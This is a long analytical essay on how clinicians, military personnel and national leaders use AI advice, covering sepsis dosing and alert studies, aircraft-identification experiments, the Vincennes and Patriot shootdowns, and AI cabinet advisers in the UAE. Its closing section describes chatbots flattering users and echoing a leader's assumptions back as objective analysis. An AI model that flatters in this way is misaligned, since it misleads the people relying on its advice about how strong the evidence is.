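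Developers hope AI can use the records of past patients to find better doses. The best-known attempt is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. It was trained on the records of about 17,000 intensive-care patients and sorts each new patient into one of 750 groups, using measurements such as blood pressure and blood tests. It then recommends the combination of fluid and vasopressor doses, out of 25 options, that it estimates will give that group the best chance of survival.

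Because researchers cannot replay old cases with different doses, they usually estimate how patients would have fared under the AI by giving extra weight to those whose doctors chose what it would have recommended. Few patients' treatment matches the AI's recommendations for long. If the doctor and the AI agree on 60% of decisions, and each decision is independent, only about 5% of patients will match through a day of six decisions. The estimate can therefore depend heavily on a few patients, who may have been less ill than the others in ways the records do not show. Sivaraman and colleagues note that critics found early models recommended nonsensical treatments and undertreated the sickest patients, and that no AI of this kind had entered clinical practice.

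### What changes a doctor's dose

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 86 intensive-care doctors prescribed fluid and vasopressor doses for patients described on a computer. Each doctor had 12 test cases. In some they received no advice, and in others they saw a chart of the doses other doctors had given similar patients, the AI Clinician's recommended doses, or those doses with an explanation. Different doctors saw the same patient with different information, so the researchers could measure how far each type of information moved doses from those prescribed without advice.

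| Information shown | Average shift in fluid dose (ml per hour) | Average shift in vasopressor dose (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI's doses | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI's doses with an explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The AI's effects were statistically significant and the other doctors' were not, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that doctors listen more to a machine than to their peers. The two effects on fluids differed by only 20 ml per hour, and the researchers compared each source with no advice, not with the other source. They also counted a change in either direction as positive, so two groups of doctors who prescribed differently by chance would show some shift even if they had ignored the information.

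The sources' advice also differed in form and size. The chart showed a range of real doses, while the AI gave a single number for each drug, and advice further from a doctor's usual dose can shift that dose more. Isolating the effect of the source would mean showing doctors identical doses and changing only whether the label named people or an AI, as Logg and colleagues did with other kinds of advice for members of the public.

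Advice of any kind made the doctors' prescriptions more alike when the recommended dose was lower than their usual one, but more varied when it was higher. A hospital that adopts an AI to make treatment more consistent could therefore make it less consistent for some patients.

### Explanations shown to experts

The explanation in this experiment listed the five measurements that best matched the patient to the group the AI had assigned. It showed why the AI chose that group, but not why the recommended dose would help. Several doctors objected that the listed measurements made little medical sense. This may be why doctors changed their doses no more with the explanation than with the recommendation alone, and a better explanation might have had a larger effect.

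Doctors who rated the explanations more useful did not follow the explained advice more closely. Consultants rated the explanations 2.0 out of 5 for usefulness, and doctors in training rated them 2.2. A hospital that chose an AI by asking doctors which explanations they found useful would learn little about how the AI would affect their prescriptions.

Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, found a similar gap between clinicians' opinions of AI advice and their decisions. They asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to think aloud while treating four patients, three of them with advice from a version of the AI Clinician. The clinicians rated the advice 0.8 points more useful on a seven-point scale when it came with an explanation like the one in the earlier experiment. But their treatment choices matched the AI's about 42% of the time whether or not the advice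 was explained, and 33% of the time when they saw no advice. Everyone saw the unexplained recommendation before the explained ones, so growing familiarity may account for some of the higher ratings.

Agreement rates also don't show much of what these clinicians did. Half of them "negotiated" with the advice, following it for one drug and not the other, or changing the amount or timing. One clinician, told to start a small dose of vasopressor, preferred to give fluids first and add the drug within a couple of hours if the fluids did not work. A simple count would record that as a rejection. Of the other 12, seven ignored the AI throughout, three followed it fully or not at all depending on how sure they felt, and two accepted at least part of its advice every time.

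Many clinicians wanted information the AI did not have. Eleven mentioned bedside checks, such as raising the patient's legs to see whether more fluid would help. One said that if the AI disagreed, they would go into the room and do such a test. Disagreement can therefore be useful even when the doctor doesn't know whether the AI is right, if there is time to gather more evidence.

### Catching dangerous advice

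Festor and colleagues put 38 intensive-care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, working monitors and a researcher playing the nurse. For each of six patients, the physicians prescribed doses, saw recommendations that supposedly came from an AI, and prescribed again. The researchers had written the recommendations, making four safe and two unsafe for each physician. The physicians then said whether they would stop the AI if it were about to give its doses automatically.

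The physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The figure for unsafe recommendations rises to 92% if it includes cases where the physician asked for a senior colleague's opinion. This assumes that the colleague would have rejected the advice, which was not tested. Physicians asked for a second opinion 40% of the time before seeing any recommendation and 57% of the time after seeing an unsafe one. Junior physicians asked for help much more often than senior ones.

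The physicians could clearly tell safe advice from unsafe, but a third of the recommendations were unsafe. If only one in 100 had been unsafe, and the physicians had stopped the same shares of safe and unsafe recommendations, about 97% of those they stopped would have been safe, because unsafe ones would have been so rare. Most of Copenhagen's alerts were false for the same reason. Stopping a safe recommendation is not necessarily a mistake, since the physician's own dose may be just as good, but it does waste any advantage the AI has.

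In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) used eye-tracking glasses to record where 19 of the physicians looked. The physicians looked at the AI's screen 37% more often when its advice was unsafe. They did not look significantly more at the AI's explanations, and Festor and colleagues found that they did not look more at the patient's chart or monitor. They apparently recognised unsafe advice without investigating how the AI had gone wrong.

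The experiment was not a fair test of whether explanations can expose errors, because the researchers showed the same explanations for a patient whether the advice was safe or unsafe. Even a careful reader might have found nothing in them to tell safe advice from unsafe. Physicians looked at each explanation an average of 94 times in unsafe cases and 75 times in safe ones, but 19 physicians were too few to show whether that difference was real. The physicians had also just examined the patient, and the unsafe doses may have looked so wrong that they saw no need to check again.

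Unsafe advice still affected prescriptions. It moved vasopressor doses by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kg per minute, compared with 0.01 for safe advice, because it was much further from what the physicians had first prescribed. After these changes, the doses of the 19 physicians in the eye-tracking group were still an average of 0.30 from the unsafe recommendations and 0.04 from the safe ones. A rough calculation gives similar weights of advice:

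unsafe advice: 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.30) = 0.21

safe advice: 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.04) = 0.20

This fits Festor and colleagues' finding that the weight physicians gave to recommendations did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe ones. It does not show that physicians who stopped the unsafe doses were influenced by them, because the 17% of unsafe recommendations that physicians did not stop could account for most of the average weight.

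A colleague's opinion had little effect. In one of each physician's two unsafe cases, the nurse followed a script and tried up to three times to change the physician's mind about whether to stop the AI. Two of the 38 physicians (5%), both junior, agreed to let through an unsafe recommendation they had meant to stop. The physicians had already announced their decisions, and a colleague whose judgment they knew might have had more influence.

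The study's conditions favoured the physicians, because the researchers deliberately made the unsafe doses extreme and nobody had to hurry. The physicians still let through about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations. They would presumably miss more if the errors were subtler or if several patients needed attention at once.

An AI that improves on current practice will sometimes recommend things that look wrong to a doctor. In Sivaraman and colleagues' 2023 sessions, eight clinicians said they expected the AI to follow the standard guidelines, and one reported "rapidly losing faith" when it recommended a vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure did not seem low. But an AI that only repeats the guidelines adds little for an expert who already knows them. Doctors who reject every unusual recommendation will avoid the worst advice but also miss any real discoveries, and they have no easy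 way to tell the two apart at the bedside because the right treatment isn't known.

### When poor advice prompts a second look

In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues tested an AI that finds the 100 past cases most like the current one, groups them by treatment, and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate. On the records of 6,928 patients, its recommendations appeared better overall than the treatments doctors had given.

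That advantage disappeared, and may have reversed, for patients with abnormal results in many parts of the body and for those with very different treatments to choose from. It did not shrink noticeably for patients who were only more severely ill. The AI was therefore weaker than its average record suggested in complex cases, where doctors are most likely to want help. One likely reason is that one or two deaths can change a treatment's ranking when only a handful of the 100 similar patients received it.

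The researchers then asked 228 American critical-care physicians to treat between four and six complex cases each, with 14 to 16 options per case. Five specialists rated every option from 1 to 7 without seeing the AI's advice, and the top-rated options counted as the best treatments, with between one and four per patient. The specialists had to settle 28 of the 88 ratings by discussion because their first scores were so far apart. The results therefore measure agreement with the panel and cannot show whether more patients would have lived.

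Each physician treated one case without advice and received the same type of advice on all the others. The advice was a single recommended treatment, a list of two or three options to consider, or a list of up to three options to avoid.

| Advice | Chose a best treatment | Expected if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
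| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did much better (56.3%) than they would have by obeying it (31.8%), but so did physicians with no advice (47.1%). The gap between following the AI and seeing its recommendation therefore mostly shows that the AI was weak on these cases. To judge whether the advice helped, the physicians who saw it must be compared with those who had none, and that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.077). The analysis the researchers had planned in advance, which used the full range of ratings, also found no clear benefit over no advice. In both analyses, though, the single recommendation led to significantly better decisions than the list of options to avoid.

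Poor advice can still improve a decision if it makes a doctor re-examine the case. In the think-aloud sessions in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, one physician was surprised that an AI favoured stopping both fluids and vasopressors. While looking for a reason, the physician realised that the patient's sedative might be lowering her blood pressure, and decided to give some fluid but stop treatment if she seemed to be recovering. Another physician disagreed with advice against vasopressors and, in working out why, identified a possible kidney complication of liver disease that strengthened the case for giving them.

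Advice can also draw attention to an option the doctor had overlooked. For one patient in those sessions, 12 of the 19 physicians who saw an AI's output considered diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid, compared with one of the six who saw no AI output. Nobody scored the decisions in these sessions, so they don't show whether the advice improved the doctors' thinking.

In the larger experiment, physicians often adapted a poor recommendation instead of accepting or ignoring it. About 39% chose a treatment one step away from the AI's, such as the same fluids with a different vasopressor plan, compared with 26% of unaided physicians on the same cases. These neighbouring treatments were far more likely to be among the best than those further away. But physicians also copied the AI's treatment exactly in 26.8% of decisions, while only 8.0% of unaided physicians chose it. This increase was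 not clearly smaller when the advice was poor. The advice seems to have led some physicians to reconsider their treatment and others to rely on the AI too much.

Moving towards poor advice helps only if the best treatment lies in that direction. There were only six cases, and in these the best treatment was often right next to the AI's recommendation. If the AI had recommended large amounts of fluid for a patient who needed none, a physician who compromised would have harmed the patient. The researchers also added this analysis after collecting the data.

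There is little direct evidence that the AI made physicians reconsider their decisions. Of the 158 physicians who left comments, seven wrote that it made them think harder about the case or reassess it, and five of those had seen a single recommendation. One felt as if "someone else was watching over me judging my decision". The lists may have worked less well because they took more effort to interpret. Some physicians disliked contradictory options side by side, and 23 said they would rather know what to do than what to avoid. When the list of options to avoid included a good treatment, the share of physicians choosing the listed options fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

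A convincing test of whether such advice is better than none would need more decisions. If the true rates were 47.1% and 56.3%, researchers would need about 460 independent decisions in each group for an 80% chance of a significant result. Sivaraman and colleagues had 225 decisions without advice. Researchers could also ask a third group to reconsider their plans without advice, and show a fourth a plausible treatment picked at random. If those groups improved as much, the benefit would come from the interruption, and a hospital could get it without an AI.

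### Sepsis alerts in real hospitals

Hospitals have been more willing to use AI to detect sepsis than to choose its treatment. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports that staff typically respond to 6% to 45% of a system's alerts, unless the hospital employs people specifically to handle them. But at five hospitals using TREWS, an early-warning system from Johns Hopkins University, staff recorded an assessment for 89% of its 31,591 alerts over two years, more than half of them within an hour.

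Staff had more reason to pay attention to TREWS than to older alerts based on simple rules, because 38% of the TREWS alerts they assessed proved to be sepsis, compared with fewer than 20% of the older ones. *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care*, a review of staff views, found that staff repeatedly cited false alarms as a reason for distrusting these systems. In *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts*, a survey of 239 Romanian nurses, alert fatigue was the factor most closely linked to an intention to override AI alerts in general. The survey recorded intentions at one point in time, so it can't show that fatigue caused them or what the nurses would do on a ward.

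An alert can also be correct and tell staff nothing new. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) reports that the widely used Epic Sepsis Model identified 87% of high-risk patients, but only 53% before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a standard test for infection. Much of its apparent success came after doctors already suspected infection. At one large health system, staff acknowledged 13% of its alerts in 2023. Mirugwe attributes the better record of TREWS largely to nurses and doctors helping to design it, though the two systems also differed in their training data, what they predicted and how much support hospitals gave them.

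Understanding the model seems to matter less. Henry and colleagues interviewed 20 doctors and nurses who used TREWS at one hospital. None fully understood how it worked, and some wrongly believed it only checked whether measurements had crossed fixed limits. They said knowing the reasoning behind a particular alert would not change their decisions. They came to trust the system by watching how it behaved with different patients, reading about how its developers had tested it, and hearing colleagues or department heads recommend it. This fits the experiments in which explanations did little to change doctors' decisions.

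People can also help ensure that clinicians consider an AI's warning. Managers at a hospital using another system, Sepsis Watch, created a dedicated nursing role for it, and *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* lists human communication among the factors that affected how well the system fitted into everyday care.

TREWS also waited until a patient showed a sign of organ damage before raising an alert. Its developers added this delay at the staff's request, so that doctors could check the warning against what they saw at the bedside. The delay probably made alerts easier to believe, but it lost some of the time an early warning is meant to gain. When Henry and colleagues asked clinicians what would persuade them to act before symptoms appeared, some wanted evidence from clinical trials. Others said they would need to dismiss an alert and later see the patient diagnosed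 with sepsis. Hospitals could give staff that experience by telling them what happened to every patient whose alert they had dismissed, including the many who never developed sepsis.

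## Cadets and civilians identifying military targets

A doctor who dismisses a sepsis alert can check the patient again an hour later, but an air-defence crew that fires at the wrong aircraft can rarely undo the mistake. Most research on how people use AI advice in such military decisions has tested civilians, because few soldiers are available for experiments.

The largest such experiment, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), had about 9,000 adult participants, roughly 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. They practised on five pictures with no time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. They then had 7 or 10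 seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft, with some features partly or completely hidden.

After most answers, participants saw a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the source as either extensively tested and trained for the task or still in testing and training. They chose at random whether each recommendation was right, so every source was wrong about half the time, regardless of how it was described.

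### Measuring the two errors

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin later gave the same test to military cadets. When an AI contradicts a person's first answer, they call it automation bias (overreliance) if the person switches to wrong advice, and algorithm aversion (underreliance) if the person rejects correct advice.

These labels fit the behaviour only loosely. Someone who follows wrong advice as often from a human analyst as from an AI is easily swayed, but not biased towards machines. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that someone who rejects correct advice may simply be confident in their own answer.

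The errors are also hard to interpret when people cannot do the task alone. Horowitz and Kahn's participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice pictures right, while guessing would have given them 2.5. A person who is guessing has no good reason to overrule an algorithm that has supposedly been extensively tested.

### Is a little knowledge of AI dangerous?

Horowitz and Kahn predicted that people who know least about AI would use its advice too little, people who know a little would use it too much, and people who know a lot would use it about as much as they should. They compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. They scored each participant's background in AI by combining two quiz questions with measures of familiarity and experience. The table shows the estimated chance that a participant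 changed an answer after AI advice.

| Measure | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity with AI | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge of AI | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience with AI | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The rise and fall are statistically significant, but they are weak evidence for the theory because the percentages count every change of answer, whether the AI was right or wrong. A rate of 20% therefore doesn't show aversion, and a rate of 25% doesn't show overreliance.

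The fall also depends on relatively few people. In Horowitz and Kahn's equation, the combined curve peaks at a score of about 0.42, but three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31. The 16% is the equation's prediction for a perfect score of 1, which nobody achieved. At the highest actual score, 0.86, the equation gives about 19%, almost the same as for people with no background in AI. Only 25 participants answered both quiz questions correctly.

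A result in the appendix is more relevant because it separates good changes of answer from bad ones. Among participants who did poorly in practice, the share of switches between right and wrong answers that corrected a mistake rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as background in AI increased. This suggests that knowing more about AI helps people tell its good advice from its bad, though people who know about AI may also pay more attention to the task.

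Horowitz and Kahn measured trust separately, by asking participants whether they agreed that AI is, for example, exciting, sinister or more accurate than humans. People with above-average trust were much more likely to change their answers if the researchers had described the AI as extensively tested. The description made little difference to people with less trust. A good test report may therefore not persuade a commander who distrusts AI in general.

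### Cadets and the public

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with the 702 participants in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice pictures identified correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Changed answer after AI advice | 6.5% | 12.1% |
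| Changed answer after human advice | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Changed answer after advice from a well-tested source | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer after advice from a source still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The figures for wrong advice cover only the easier pictures, where participants could check the AI's answer against a guide. These figures are adjusted for differences in age, sex, practice score, AI background and trust in AI. The cadets made 20 of these errors but would have made about 46 at the public's rate, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

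Kahn and colleagues don't report how often either group followed a human analyst who was wrong. The best substitute is how often each group changed its answers overall, although these rates are about twice as high in the study's summary tables, at 14% for cadets and 23% for the public. Cadets changed their answers 46% less often than the public after AI advice and 45% less often after human advice, so they seem to have been harder to sway in general, not especially resistant to machines.

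Cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answers for a well-tested source as for one still in testing, while the public barely distinguished between them. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of calibrated trust. It was sensible given the descriptions, but it could not make the cadets more accurate here because the well-tested sources were no more reliable than the others.

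The reported rates of algorithm aversion, 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public, are much less informative. Kahn and colleagues counted 229 cases among the cadets, out of what appear to be all 516 easier pictures with AI advice. The AI would have been right on about 258 of those pictures, and even cadets who guessed every time would have disagreed with its right answers only about 129 times. The count therefore seems to include cadets who were already right and kept their answer because the AI agreed. The study can't show whether cadets reject good advice as often as civilians do, or whether aversion is more common than automation bias.

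### Did military education make the difference?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training in AI and decision-making may explain why cadets followed wrong advice less often, but they acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Skill at the task is at least as plausible an explanation. The cadets did far better in practice, and someone who recognises an aircraft has good reason to reject a wrong answer.

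Adjusting for practice scores probably removed only part of this difference, because five pictures are too few to measure skill well. Guessing alone would produce about 80% of the variation in the public's scores. The cadets may also have tried harder, because their course director invited them and offered a small amount of course credit.

Greater knowledge of AI does not seem to explain the gap. Cadets scored 0.41 on the AI background index and the public 0.25, but a person's score did not predict whether they followed wrong advice. Cadets' general trust in AI was slightly higher than the public's (0.61 versus 0.59). They were also more enthusiastic about AI, but less inclined to believe it was more accurate than people.

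Self-selection is another problem. West Point chooses its cadets from people who want to become officers, and only 236 of the 529 invited to the study completed it. The cadets were also 72% male, while the public sample, which came from nine countries, was 43% male.

The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little because the pictures were the same and most people still know little about AI. But someone who had seen a chatbot invent facts in the meantime may have understood the words "AI algorithm" differently. A stronger study would test cadets when they arrive and again before they graduate, along with students at an ordinary university over the same years.

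### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues cite this as an example of algorithm aversion, saying that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the plane as an airliner but the crew rejected its answer. The Stanley Center, a policy organisation, says instead that Aegis mistook the airliner for a fighter and the crew trusted the system too much.

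The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contradicts both. It found that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, so the crew had to. But the system did collect accurate data, which showed that the plane was climbing steadily and transmitting the kind of code airliners use.

The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airport that military aircraft also used. A crew member picked up a military code and reported an F-14 fighter. The code probably came from an aircraft on the ground, because his equipment was still set to check the area around the airport. Another sailor soon began reporting that the plane was descending, although his screen would have shown it climbing. Less than four minutes after learning of the possible threat, the captain, Will Rogers, decided to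 fire.

Rogers relied on an experienced officer to advise him about aircraft. That officer could have checked the altitude on his console, but believed his colleagues instead. He told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he considered reliable. The investigators concluded that Rogers had acted prudently given what he had heard, but that he might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data.

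The investigators thought stress had led the sailor to unconsciously distort the data to fit the attack he expected, which they called "scenario fulfillment". Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) reports that later researchers put more blame on information overload and poor displays. The ship's large screens did not show altitude, and operators had to compare successive readings to work out whether a plane was climbing. An engineer with combat experience had argued unsuccessfully for a simple indicator in the 1970s.

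Cox (2018) gives another explanation in *The Fog of War*. The computer had assigned the airliner a new tracking number, and its old number now belonged to a US Navy jet that was descending. When Rogers asked about the old number, he got accurate information about the jet instead of the airliner. The official investigators ruled out one kind of tracking mix-up, but their timeline shows the old number passing to another aircraft. If Cox is right, the crew's mistake was using an outdated tracking number more than rejecting the computer's data.

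Too much faith in Aegis may also have contributed. Cox reports that David Carlson, captain of the nearby frigate USS Sides, correctly judged the plane to be an airliner. Carlson did not tell the Vincennes because he assumed its more advanced radar gave its crew a better picture than his own.

### The Patriot shootdowns

The US Army's Patriot missile crews offer a clearer example of people trusting a machine that was wrong. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot system misidentified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, according to Ding, and shot the jet down, killing both airmen. Operators and pilots already knew that the system was poor at telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones.

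Commanders then ordered crews to keep their launchers on standby, so that someone could check again before firing. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) describes how this safeguard failed about a week later. Radar interference made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, but the system was in automatic mode. It immediately fired a missile that hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

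In the Tornado case, the crew relied too heavily on a wrong classification. In the F/A-18 case, the officer either did not know or forgot what the machine would do next, and never decided to follow its advice. Training people to question an AI's recommendations would not by itself prevent that kind of mistake.

Hawley, an Army psychologist who had warned in 1992 about using Patriot in automatic mode, mostly blames the Army. The crews did what it had trained them to do, and after the 1991 Gulf War it had cut their training and used less experienced crews. Their commanding general asked how to keep people alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The Army has since taught crews to question the system's classifications, but Hawley still considers their training too short.

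CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis and concluded that an organisation's doctrine and training can build in automation bias. This limits what the West Point results can predict. A cadet who rejects a wrong answer in a survey might accept it later in a unit whose procedures treat the machine as correct.

### From a survey to combat

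Participants in the aircraft test had only seconds for their first answer, but nobody was in danger or had to fight gunboats at the same time. They also formed their own view before seeing the advice, as in most of the laboratory experiments. A Patriot crew may instead start with the machine's classification and have only a minute to find a reason to doubt it.

The AI in the survey was also wrong far more often than any military would tolerate. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Crews may therefore be most prone to these errors with a system that has been right for months. The survey couldn't measure failures to act when a machine gives no warning, because participants always had to identify the aircraft first.

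In the survey, mistaking a friendly aircraft for an enemy counted the same as the reverse. Rogers, by contrast, had to weigh the lives on an unidentified plane against those of his crew, a year after an Iraqi aircraft had mistakenly attacked another American ship, the USS Stark. A captain in that position might fire to protect his crew even if he thought the aircraft was probably harmless.

The survey is better for comparing how people respond to different descriptions of an adviser than for estimating how often crews will make mistakes. Realistic exercises could help with that estimate. After the Vincennes disaster, investigators recommended exercises in which some incoming drones would fly like commercial aircraft. If organisers also included false reports from colleagues and wrong classifications from the machine, they could see which ones a busy crew believed.

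## AI advisers in cabinets and national security councils

National leaders usually have more time to decide than a Patriot crew, and more advisers. In June 2025, the United Arab Emirates announced that from January 2026 its National Artificial Intelligence System would be an advisory member of the cabinet, of a ministerial council that reviews policy, and of the boards of federal bodies and government companies, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle with focus on foreign trade*. It would analyse these bodies' decisions in real time and give technical advice. Middle East AI News' *AI advisors for all UAE government* reports that the government had already tried out the system with the cabinet, and Abu Dhabi Media Office's *National Artificial Intelligence System* now describes it as a member of all these boards.

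The plan has since grown. In April 2026, the government added AI to the ministerial council's name and made it responsible for supervising AI projects, as part of a two-year plan to move half of government work to agentic AI, which can carry out tasks with little supervision (WAM's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council* (2026); WAM is the state news agency). In September, the cabinet launched the Cabinet AI Advisor, a system of 32 specialised AI advisers that assess the financial, economic, social and environmental effects of each proposal (WAM's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting* (2026)). The cabinet also approved an AI-supported process for issuing its decisions. The system links each new topic to relevant past cabinet decisions and gives a final recommendation on it (The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools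 in UAE* (2026)).

Specialists quoted in WAM's *Emirati experts* (2026) say that ministers will still use their own judgment and remain accountable. Official statements give no figures on how often ministers follow the AI or how its recommendations turn out. A strategy approved in November aims to at least halve the time government operations take and improve the "quality and accuracy" of government outputs by 90%, according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026). The accuracy of a policy recommendation will be much harder to measure than the time paperwork takes.

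Having 32 advisers may add less than it seems to. If several of them estimate the same thing, such as a policy's cost, their average is as accurate as that of

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent advisers, where n is the number of advisers and r the correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.2, 32 advisers are worth about four independent ones, and with 0.5, about two. Advisers that run on the same underlying model or read the same documents could easily have correlations that high. The formula matters less if each specialist answers a different question.

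WAM reports that the advisers also draw only on "an approved set of inputs and sources". This helps protect secrets and keep out planted falsehoods, but it gives influence to whoever approves the list, because the AI can't warn ministers about anything missing from those sources.

### An AI at a crisis meeting

In *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024) describe a workshop on how an AI adviser might affect America's National Security Council. They gave technology and regional experts a hypothetical crisis in which China blockaded Taiwan, then gave them an imaginary AI assistant that could propose military actions and explain the likely consequences.

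The experts immediately wanted to know how the system worked and why it recommended what it did, and to compare its recommendations with the views of the human experts in the room. The AI became one more adviser that the group had to decide whether to trust. Chivvis and Kavanagh conclude that AI could slow decisions down, even though American defence officials promote it as a way to speed them up. An AI can draft options in minutes, but each additional option gives the council more to discuss.

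An opponent's AI could cause further delay. The experts at the workshop considered a fake video of Chinese forces arresting Taiwan's president. Officials would need time to establish that it was fake, and by then the public might already be demanding a tougher response. The experts also struggled to interpret China's intentions when told that China had put an AI in charge of some decisions, because an aggressive move might be deliberate policy or a malfunction. Chivvis and Kavanagh cite an experiment by Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg in which people were more willing to retaliate after an accidental killing of Americans if an AI-enabled weapon was involved than if only a human operator was.

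The workshop is better evidence about first encounters with an AI adviser than about long-term use. The assistant was imaginary, and officials who had used a real one every day for a year might ask it fewer questions. No second group handled the same crisis without an AI, so nobody can say how much the assistant slowed the participants down.

Chivvis and Kavanagh think AI could either reduce groupthink or make it worse. An AI could argue against the favoured plan or point out an option everyone had missed. But especially when time is short, officials may not dare to contradict an AI they think is nearly infallible, a situation one expert compared to having Henry Kissinger at the table.

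Much depends on the order in which people speak, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose five advisers are each right 70% of the time, an AI is right 80% of the time, and all their errors are independent.

| How the council decides | Chance of being right |
|---|---|
| The five advisers vote without the AI | 83.7% |
| Three advisers adopt the AI's answer, then all five vote | 80.0% |
| The five advisers vote first, and the AI settles any 3–2 vote | 88.1% |

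In the second case, three of the advisers have become more accurate individually, but the council has become less accurate. The three always vote with the AI and form a majority, so the council's decision is always the AI's answer. Real advisers read much of the same intelligence, so voting improves accuracy less than it does in these cases. Still, a council would benefit from recording its members' views before anyone sees the AI's. The UAE's ministers could lose the benefit of independent judgment if they read the system's final recommendation before forming their own views.

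### Whose AI to believe

An AI adviser could also shift power between departments. Chivvis and Kavanagh argue that a system will tend to reflect the assumptions of the organisation that builds it, and that the departments with the most money will probably build the best ones. In Washington, that could give the Department of Defense more influence and the State Department less. A president might then hear the Pentagon's view twice, from the defence secretary and from an apparently neutral AI system.

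One response is to give the president a separate AI. An article in Lawfare argues that a president without a "Presidential Model" would fall behind chief executives and even the president's own subordinates. It suggests that AI would have improved American intelligence during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the CIA vastly underestimated the number of Soviet troops on the island. AI might have helped if the files contained unread evidence of more troops, but if the files were wrong, an AI trained to rely on them would have repeated the mistake and given the president a second source for the same wrong estimate.

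If the president's AI and the Pentagon's give conflicting advice, the president has to find out why. The two systems may be using different reports or different assumptions about the opponent, or they may give different weight to the risk of war. Differences over reports and assumptions are disputes about facts, but the weight given to war is a judgment about how much risk the country should take. A president who treats that judgment as a technical question is leaving it to whoever configured the AI.

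### Hearing one's own view back

A leader whose government owns the AI could still be told what they already believe. The political scientist Yarhi-Milo (2026), in *What Happens When AI Is the President’s Advisor?*, warns that AI may amplify leaders' biases by returning their own assumptions "with the authority of objective analysis". This could happen because chatbots tend to flatter users. It could also happen in the UAE's system because it relates new proposals to past cabinet decisions and national priorities. Doing so could keep policy consistent, but it could also lead the cabinet to treat an old mistake as a precedent.

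Human advisers also repeat the leader's view. Leaders choose their advisers, often because they share the same outlook, and can dismiss those who become tiresome. It is therefore useful to compare how often human and AI advisers repeat the leader's view, and how well the leader takes this into account in each case.

Suppose a president thinks there is a 70% chance that a rival is bluffing, and consults an adviser whose honest judgment would be right 80% of the time. The table shows what the president should believe after hearing the answer.

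| Adviser | Chance of a bluff if the adviser agrees | If the adviser disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives an honest view | 90% | 37% |
| Repeats the president's view half the time | 78% | 37% |
| Always repeats the president's view | 70% | Never happens |

Whether an adviser is a person or a machine, occasional flattery makes its agreement much weaker evidence than an honest adviser's, but leaves its disagreement just as strong. Yarhi-Milo warns that a president may recognise and discount a courtier's flattery but treat an AI's agreement as honest analysis. The president in this example would then be 90% sure of a bluff when the evidence justified only 78%.

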